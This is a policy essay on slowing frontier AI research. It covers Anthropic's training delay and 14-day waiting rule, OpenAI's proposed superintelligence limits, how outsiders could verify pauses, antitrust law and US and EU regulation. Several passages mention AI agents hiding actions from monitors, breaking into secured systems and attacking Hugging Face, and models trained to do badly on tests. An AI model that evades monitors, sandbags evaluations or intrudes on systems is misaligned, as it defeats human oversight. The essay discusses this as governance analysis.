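Anthropic's six-week delay affects research more directly. The company is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead.

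However, the next model may arrive less than six weeks late. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so Anthropic may start training in January with better methods than it had in November. Anthropic also kept selling its existing products and released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

### What a wait of 14 days does

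Anthropic's 14-day rule covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it can use the model immediately for work on alignment, security and safety. Capability research continues with older models. The wait sets researchers back by a little over two days if the new model would let them work 20% faster than the previous one, and by more than nine days if it would triple their speed.

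A waiting period matters most if each model can build its successor almost immediately. A 14-day wait between generations would then allow at most 26 generations in a year, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would allow only four to six. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* takes the difference between the two waits as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next.

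### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits that developers would know in advance. First, developers would limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, and would raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants this limit even for a perfectly aligned AI, since people may not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Second, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would mainly concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI chose this because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

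OpenAI favours using perplexity to set the thresholds, alongside other evaluations. A model's perplexity is the exponential of its log-perplexity, so it also falls as the model gets better at predicting text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity of 0.8 below which OpenAI saw transformative abilities is a perplexity of about 2.2, if the logarithms are natural.

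Two companies can compare their scores only if they use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. A model trained on the text will score too well, so somebody would have to keep the text secret. These problems look solvable. Abilities that do not come from better prediction are harder to deal with. A company could stop at an agreed perplexity and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, better tools or more time to work on each task. It could also run more copies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did more together than one could have done alone, and a score for a single model cannot measure that.

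Perplexity also gives no natural way to state how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do. By this measure, AI overtook people years before it could do most of their work.

Like Pachocki's earlier proposal, the statement doesn't specify a first limit. It also omits who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the limits, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman has called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until OpenAI and its competitors settle those details, the proposal doesn't require any company to slow down.

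### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it delayed by six weeks, or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this its main objection to the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the following weeks refining it anyway.

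A delay is harder to verify than a pause. If a company says it has stopped all training, an inspector can check its computers for training jobs. But an inspector who finds no new run in December cannot tell from the computers whether the company would otherwise have started one in November.

Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had chosen to put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did reschedule something. Employees who knew the delay was a sham could also expose it.

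Embedded evaluators could provide more regular evidence. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (discussed in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). It also reported that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. No outsider could have measured this from public models. Still, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

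METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw during a pilot review at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. That is understandable, but it means companies still choose some of what evaluators see or publish.

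Evaluators could deal with the missing start date if a company gave them its training schedule in advance. They could also use records of which jobs used the new model to check whether the company followed the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not said anyone will do this, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research. Safety research can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a method that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning may help researchers do both.

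How quickly a company announces that it has resumed training also matters. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A competitor that had paused in response could have stayed paused for three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again.

### Who decides when a pause ends

OpenAI ended its September pause when its own tests satisfied it, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough. Tech Trenches argues that a company can end this kind of pause whenever it wants. But a fixed end date could be worse, because it may arrive before the work is done, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied. Anthropic's engineers also know better than most outsiders whether a repair works. However, their company loses ground with each extra week, which is a reason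 to have someone else confirm their judgement. Before pausing, a company could also publish the standard it must meet to resume, so that it can't lower the standard unnoticed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with something smaller. They ask every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside can stop a project, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
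2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems produce their successors too quickly for people to examine the work?

A useful answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has ever stopped anything, the organisation should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the best sign of control, because a count of stops leaves out problems that people corrected earlier.

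OpenAI's September pause partly meets this test. It has dates and a length, and work did stop. However, news reports attribute the decision to resume to OpenAI, not to an accountable person. Amodei has publicly put his name to Anthropic's delay, but no outside observer has confirmed the delay. On the second question, Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. On the third, they want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and to check it. Anthropic's 14 days set a minimum wait for one use of a model, whether or not the checks are finished.

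One laboratory could publish such answers without waiting for the others. They would disclose who makes decisions but not how capable its models are, so competitors would learn little. But the laboratory could answer all three questions honestly without slowing down.

### What the microbiologists did in 1974

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is perhaps the best-known case of researchers stopping their own work. In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They had no power to enforce the request, but no breach came to light before the Asilomar conference.

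About 140 people attended, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

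The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments had several advantages over a pause in AI research. It covered only a short list of experiments. Everyone knew when a meeting would reconsider it, and many people beyond a single laboratory took part in the decision to resume. Scientists who broke it would have had trouble publishing their results, whereas an AI company can use a model internally without telling anyone. Waiting also cost little, because hardly anyone was making money from the technology yet.

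Scientists kept to an unenforced moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975. But in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke a formal rule while racing other groups to isolate the gene for insulin, a valuable product. The team used a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before the National Institutes of Health had certified it as safe, and later destroyed the material it had made.

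### Investors and computing contracts

AI companies have far more money at stake. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. It told investors in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A late model therefore costs it sales quite soon.

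In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI, even though it admitted that safety might not keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which the company says it needs to keep up with its rivals. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will pace its research only if the whole industry does. On that reading, the six-week delay is a small exception.

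Computing contracts add to the pressure. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, and Mowshowitz puts the total commitment at roughly $800 billion. Under one contract, with SpaceXAI, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Six weeks of those payments come to about $4.3 billion. The delay doesn't waste all of this money, because the same chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments. But a company with such bills needs its revenue to keep growing, and that revenue comes from new models.

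Investors may have less power over Anthropic than these figures suggest. Mowshowitz reports that the founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. He also found that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, so it can afford to wait six weeks. The founders can therefore resist shareholders who want the company to move faster, but the Trust can't stop the founders from speeding up if the employees agree with them.

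The delay did not bring down Anthropic's share price, at least at first. The shares rose by about 10% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to Global News. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. A longer delay, or one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers, would be a better test of what investors will accept.

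### Slowing down together and competition law

If the leading companies slowed down together, each would lose less to its rivals. But competition law may prevent them from agreeing to it. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by their effects on competition.

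Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The court held that companies may not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to hold back better models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

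European competition law explicitly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to slow AI research would differ from theirs because it would hold back a technology that may kill people rather than one that protects them. European law can excuse an agreement that brings enough benefits and gives consumers a fair share of them, but no court has decided whether a lower risk of extinction would count as such a benefit.

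Even a public offer to slow down can raise antitrust concerns. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with analysts to signal that the company would stop cutting prices if its rival did the same. An AI company that publicly offers to slow down if its competitors do is also inviting them to compete less, though regulators might treat a safety pledge differently from an offer about prices.

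Companies still have lawful ways to influence one another. Each may slow down on its own, and others may follow its example if they make no agreement, so the Race to the Top carries little legal risk. Companies can also develop common safety tests through an open standards body, and courts generally treat such standards more leniently than limits on output. An agreement to run the same test before a release looks like a safety standard, but an agreement not to train before January looks more like a cartel. OpenAI's capability thresholds could resemble either. They would be easier to defend if any company that showed sufficient safeguards could go ahead than if every company had to stop at the same level regardless of its safeguards.

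Companies that want more certainty can ask the US Department of Justice whether it would challenge their plan. Its answer does not bind the courts, and customers could still sue. Companies take less legal risk if they jointly ask the government to slow all of them down. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying from the Sherman Act since 1961, even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition.

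## What national law can do about the pace

A national government can remove most of the disadvantage a company faces when it slows down alone, because it can impose the same limit on every company in its territory from the same day. The companies don't have to make any agreement with one another, so competition law isn't an obstacle. The government can also send inspectors to check that companies follow the limit and punish any that exceed it.

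The punishment for breaking the limit has to be large. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model where both firms end up racing, a firm that races gains one year's profit if its rival holds back and about a year and a half's if its rival races too. It will hold back whatever its rival does only if it expects to lose more than the larger amount by breaking the limit. If inspectors catch half of the offenders, the fine has to be about three years' profit. California's law on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine a large developer of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. Neither fine would deter a company that expected to win the market by cheating, but an order to stop training or withdraw a product might.

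### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for the few companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News describe its five principles in detail:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts to train the model and when it starts to use it internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
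2. Testing and audits. A government agency, or private testers with a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its next frontier models, though it could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
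5. Capability thresholds. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model above a certain level of ability if its safeguards had not improved to match.

The waiting period and the capability thresholds limit pace directly. A risk assessment delays a training run only for as long as it takes to write, unless a regulator can use it to stop the run. Embedded evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but without them a regulator would hardly know when a company had started using a new model.

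The waiting period applies only to a model that is "much more capable" than the one before, so a company could avoid it by training a series of models, each slightly better than the last. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with the best one the company was using two or three months earlier.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computation, though his essay gives no values for the thresholds. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 gives one reason for this. The company expects dangerous models to need less computation over time, so a fixed cap would eventually let them through. However, a company knows how much computation it will use before a training run begins, but can measure a model's abilities only once training is under way. A regulator who wants to stop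 training at a given level of ability therefore has to test the model during training.

### What happens if the regulator does nothing

Proposals with similar aims can differ in who has to act. Under a licensing system, a company waits until an agency approves its model, so an overworked agency slows research down. If the agency instead has only the power to block, the company can go ahead until the agency objects, and an overworked agency lets models through unreviewed. Amodei's waiting period applies automatically for the first 60 to 90 days, then ends unless the agency extends it.

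The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal whose main requirement is a government evaluation of every frontier model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, would carry out the evaluations, but it could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would restrain companies only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with them.

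Licensing carries the opposite danger, that an agency may refuse too often if it is blamed for every disaster but not for cures that arrive late. An automatic wait with a fixed end limits both kinds of failure, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers more exact limits. It suggests that the government start with the simplest rules and move on to ones that work better but are harder to administer.

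The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computation to serve outside customers, leaving none for training new models. They could still earn money, but they could also prepare data for later training runs and keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until rules for resuming are ready.

Under the next option, each company would use at least 70% of its computation to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because they could otherwise have customers do the forbidden research for them.

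Because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25%. A company that secretly used this computation to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But publication discourages a company from using its best methods in safety experiments, because they would leak, so researchers may learn less about its real models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, see what companies publish, and raise the minimum later.

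A limit on the share of computation that companies spend on capability research allows more research as they get more chips. Suppose a company now spends half its computation on capability research and the law cuts this to 5%, a tenth as much. If its total computation quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, it will be doing as much capability research as before the law after about 20 months. The group wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the permitted shares in response.

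Instead of dividing up computation, the law could allow only older AI models to do AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. At most four generations of models could then build one another in three years, compared with four to six in a single year under Amodei's waiting period. Customers would also usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give the public time to respond. The rule would have a large effect only if AI turns out to be very good at improving itself, so the group hopes that people who doubt an intelligence explosion could accept it too.

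The last option is a cap on risk, which the group thinks would be the best system if a government ran it well. Several outside assessors, each with employee-level access, would estimate the danger from a company's work over the coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. Unlike a limit on computation, this would give companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, or to withdraw a model that had misbehaved, because either step would lower their estimated risk.

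To illustrate the cap, the group starts from Gan's scenario of a 75% risk over an 18-month takeoff and supposes that regulation could reduce the risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month, which the group calls enormously high. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

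A monthly cap also permits more total risk the longer the takeoff lasts. Three companies that each use their full 1% every month create a total risk of 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30. If the law slows companies down, it also has to lower the monthly cap or limit the total.

| Proposal | Where it puts the limit | What an inspector checks | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve the next | Which jobs used the new model | Many small improvements |
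| Amodei, capability thresholds | No further training or deployment without matching safeguards | Test results | Training models to do badly in tests |
| AI Futures Project, pause | All computation serves customers | What the chips are doing | Preparing data for later |
| AI Futures Project, shares | About 5% of computation for capability research | The division of computation | Research on customers' data |
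| AI Futures Project, older models | Nine months before a model does any AI research | Which model did which work | Passing research off as other work |
| AI Futures Project, risk cap | About 1% a month for each company | The company's evidence of safety | Putting pressure on the assessors |

The choice also affects when the slowdown comes. Fixed shares of computation slow progress mostly early, while models are still fairly weak, whereas the rule about older models slows it more once models are highly capable. The AI Futures Project considers a later slowdown more valuable, because the dangers are greater then and researchers have better AI systems to help them.

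The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether it should begin now. Their median forecasts for when AI will reach that ability range from 2027 to 2030. All support starting moderate trials immediately, such as setting a minimum share of computation for safety research, somewhere between 5% and 20%.

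### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws in force limits how quickly a company may improve its models. Most require disclosure, and some let a regulator control what reaches the public.

| Measure | Status | Disclosure | Release | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
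| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Partly | No | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
| China, generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes, to officials | Yes, for public services | No |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | In an emergency | In an emergency |
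| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Not its main purpose | Yes | Yes |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported while the dangers were still too unclear for stricter rules. California's law comes closest to regulating the research itself. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, report critical incidents, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials can therefore learn of a danger before a model is released, but the law gives them no power to stop the work.

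Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei writes that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that breaks it risks only damage to its reputation and the president's displeasure.

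The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which gives it more power over release than the American states have. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and purely internal use may not count as placing it on the market. A company could therefore use a model to build its successor without selling that model in Europe. The law affects pace through revenue, because a model that cannot enter the European market earns less.

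China's 2023 rules require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before serving the Chinese public. The rules also restrict what the services may produce. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public, so the rules do not limit how fast a laboratory can improve an unreleased model.

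### Bills before Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The bill with the most bipartisan support is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

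This emergency power covers research, which the laws in force do not, but its reach depends heavily on the word "imminent". If a model is harmless by itself but will help build a dangerous one two generations later, a company could argue that no catastrophe is imminent until the dangerous model exists. The power is better suited to an accident in progress, such as agents loose on the internet, than to research that is moving too fast.

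Trahan is rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. The new version would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These requirements would give officials the information they need to limit the pace of AI research, but would not yet set a limit.

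The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Models in 2026 already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July, so what the ban covers depends on whether a system must meet every criterion or only some.

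Other proposals would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, or would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote in the November elections, which gave the Democrats majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Democrats are 11 senators and about 31 representatives short of two-thirds, so a law that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes.

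### The dispute over preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, so it could replace the states' rules on AI with stricter ones, weaker ones or none at all. This matters for pace because one state's law can sometimes affect much of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, so a waiting period there could affect two of the leading developers without Congress acting. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement may be enough for some of its proposals, though companies could challenge a state law in court or move their research elsewhere.

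Opponents of state AI rules first tried to stop them without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December the president signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, later proposed that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules, which override them.

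The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado weakened its AI act before any court had ruled on suits against it. Political pressure can also work without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier AI, and the bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but it would not have required a slowdown.

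Newer proposals offer federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force.

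Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said of the three-year limit that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Even under Amodei's waiting period, three years would leave time for 12 to 18 generations of models. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group of technology companies, argued that different rules in every state are especially hard on small businesses, and asked for one national standard. His objection is a reason for uniform rules but not for weak ones, because a national standard can be as strict as the strictest state's.

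Anthropic's position on whether federal law should override state AI laws has been less steady than Amodei's essays suggest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding them unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Between the two, in October, a draft bill from Anthropic came to light that would have overridden state laws, according to Diario TI. The draft is consistent with the policy paper if it was strong enough, but overriding state laws would still have stopped states from setting stricter rules.

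### The administration's case against slowing

The Trump administration mainly argues that the United States is in a race to lead in AI and that regulation would help its rivals win. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On the day he signed the accord with the companies, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Whether a country that slowed down would lose its lead depends on what its rivals do.

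The administration also objects to the cost of regulation at home, arguing in Executive Order 14365 that fifty sets of state rules burden start-ups in particular. Schruers's trade group estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate uses the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

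Even if the figure is right, it concerns the use of AI more than research on it. A law can slow research while still letting businesses use existing models. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would even push companies to serve more customers. Businesses would still lose something, because models would improve more slowly and some of the gains might come only from systems that nobody has built yet.

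### Slow legislatures and uninformed officials

Making and enforcing a law takes far longer than developing a new generation of AI models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The advice to legislators also changes quickly. In June 2026 Amodei asked for a power to block the release of dangerous models and warned against regulating before the evidence justified it. By November he wanted regulators to be able to stop training and internal use as well.

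A legislature can keep up with AI research better if it lets an agency set the thresholds and the length of a wait, instead of writing those numbers into law. But broad powers can leave basic terms unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Trials would help, because inspectors could find such problems before an urgent decision depended on resolving them. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a simple pause today with little preparation, though some of the project's other proposals may need a vote in Congress.

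Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. Amodei concedes that officials often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, a general point that economists associate with Friedrich Hayek. Early rules may therefore require useless paperwork and miss the real danger. Embedded evaluators are meant to close the knowledge gap, but the companies want to hire people with the same skills and can usually pay more.

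Written reports are easier to manipulate. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. He supports mandatory risk reports and audits, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. A company could also manipulate tests by training a model to do badly at AI research during them. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to detect this by training the model further on such tasks, which should bring out abilities it already has, and by searching the company's records for signs of deception.

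These difficulties are a reason to prefer limits that an inspector can check without judging how dangerous a model is. An inspector with the right access can find out which model did a piece of research, or how many chips served customers, more easily than whether a company's monthly risk is 0.8% or 3%. Simple limits also slow down some harmless work, and a government that starts with them accepts this in exchange for rules it can apply.

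### Who writes the rules

Large companies may shape the law to keep rivals out, which economists call regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this objection to Amodei's proposal. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams let established companies write the rules and "close the club behind them".

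Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies. Anthropic's framework in June covered developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below those thresholds would have no new duties. The duties would begin just as it became a serious competitor, but by then it could probably pay for an audit. A waiting period could even favour newcomers if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, because it would delay the leader but not companies that were catching up.

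Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak for everyone. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes in his essays. This form of capture may be worse for the pace of research than the kind that shuts out newcomers, which at least leaves fewer companies in the race. A law with no power to stop companies leaves the race unchanged and may persuade the public that somebody is in control.

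Le Pogam also objects that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. In his June essay, Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and he wanted to limit the power to block a model to four specific risks. The AI Futures Project would reduce the risk of officials abusing their power by choosing a limit that is hard to apply unfairly. A rule that every company must give 70% of its computation to customers applies to all of them equally, so a government can't easily use it against one it dislikes. Auditors can also check afterwards whether officials ignored a violation. A risk assessor who favours one company is harder to catch, because nobody can prove that a risk estimate of 0.5% was dishonest.

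### Governments that want to go faster

Governments also buy AI, and one that wants advanced systems for its armed forces or intelligence services has a reason to hurry the companies it regulates. It may exempt the work it values most, as the EU did when it excluded systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act. Such an exemption could undo a limit on the pace of AI research. If a law barred a company from using a new model for commercial research for 90 days, the company could still use it at once under an exempt defence contract, and the resulting methods would be hard to keep out of the company's other products.

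Speed does not serve all of a military's interests. A military needs systems that follow orders, and it gains little from a breakthrough that a foreign spy can copy. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might obtain an advanced system soon after an American company develops it. A government that used a slowdown to improve security could end up with a larger lead where it matters most. But progress would be slower at first, and officials who believe a rival is about to overtake them may not be willing to wait.

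## Whether a country that slows down alone loses its lead

The usual objection to slowing AI research in the United States is that China would not slow down. Amodei gave this reason in January 2026 for why American companies could not take more time, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes both men and rejects the idea that America is in a race it must win no matter what.

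The objection has four premises:

1. China keeps its speed when the United States slows down.
2. The United States then loses its lead.
3. A Chinese lead is more dangerous than an American one to humanity, and not only to the United States.
4. That extra danger is larger than the danger that slowing down removes.

If any of these claims is false, the objection fails as an argument on behalf of humanity. For a government that considers only its own citizens' interests, it is enough that a Chinese lead would be bad for them.

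### How far behind China is

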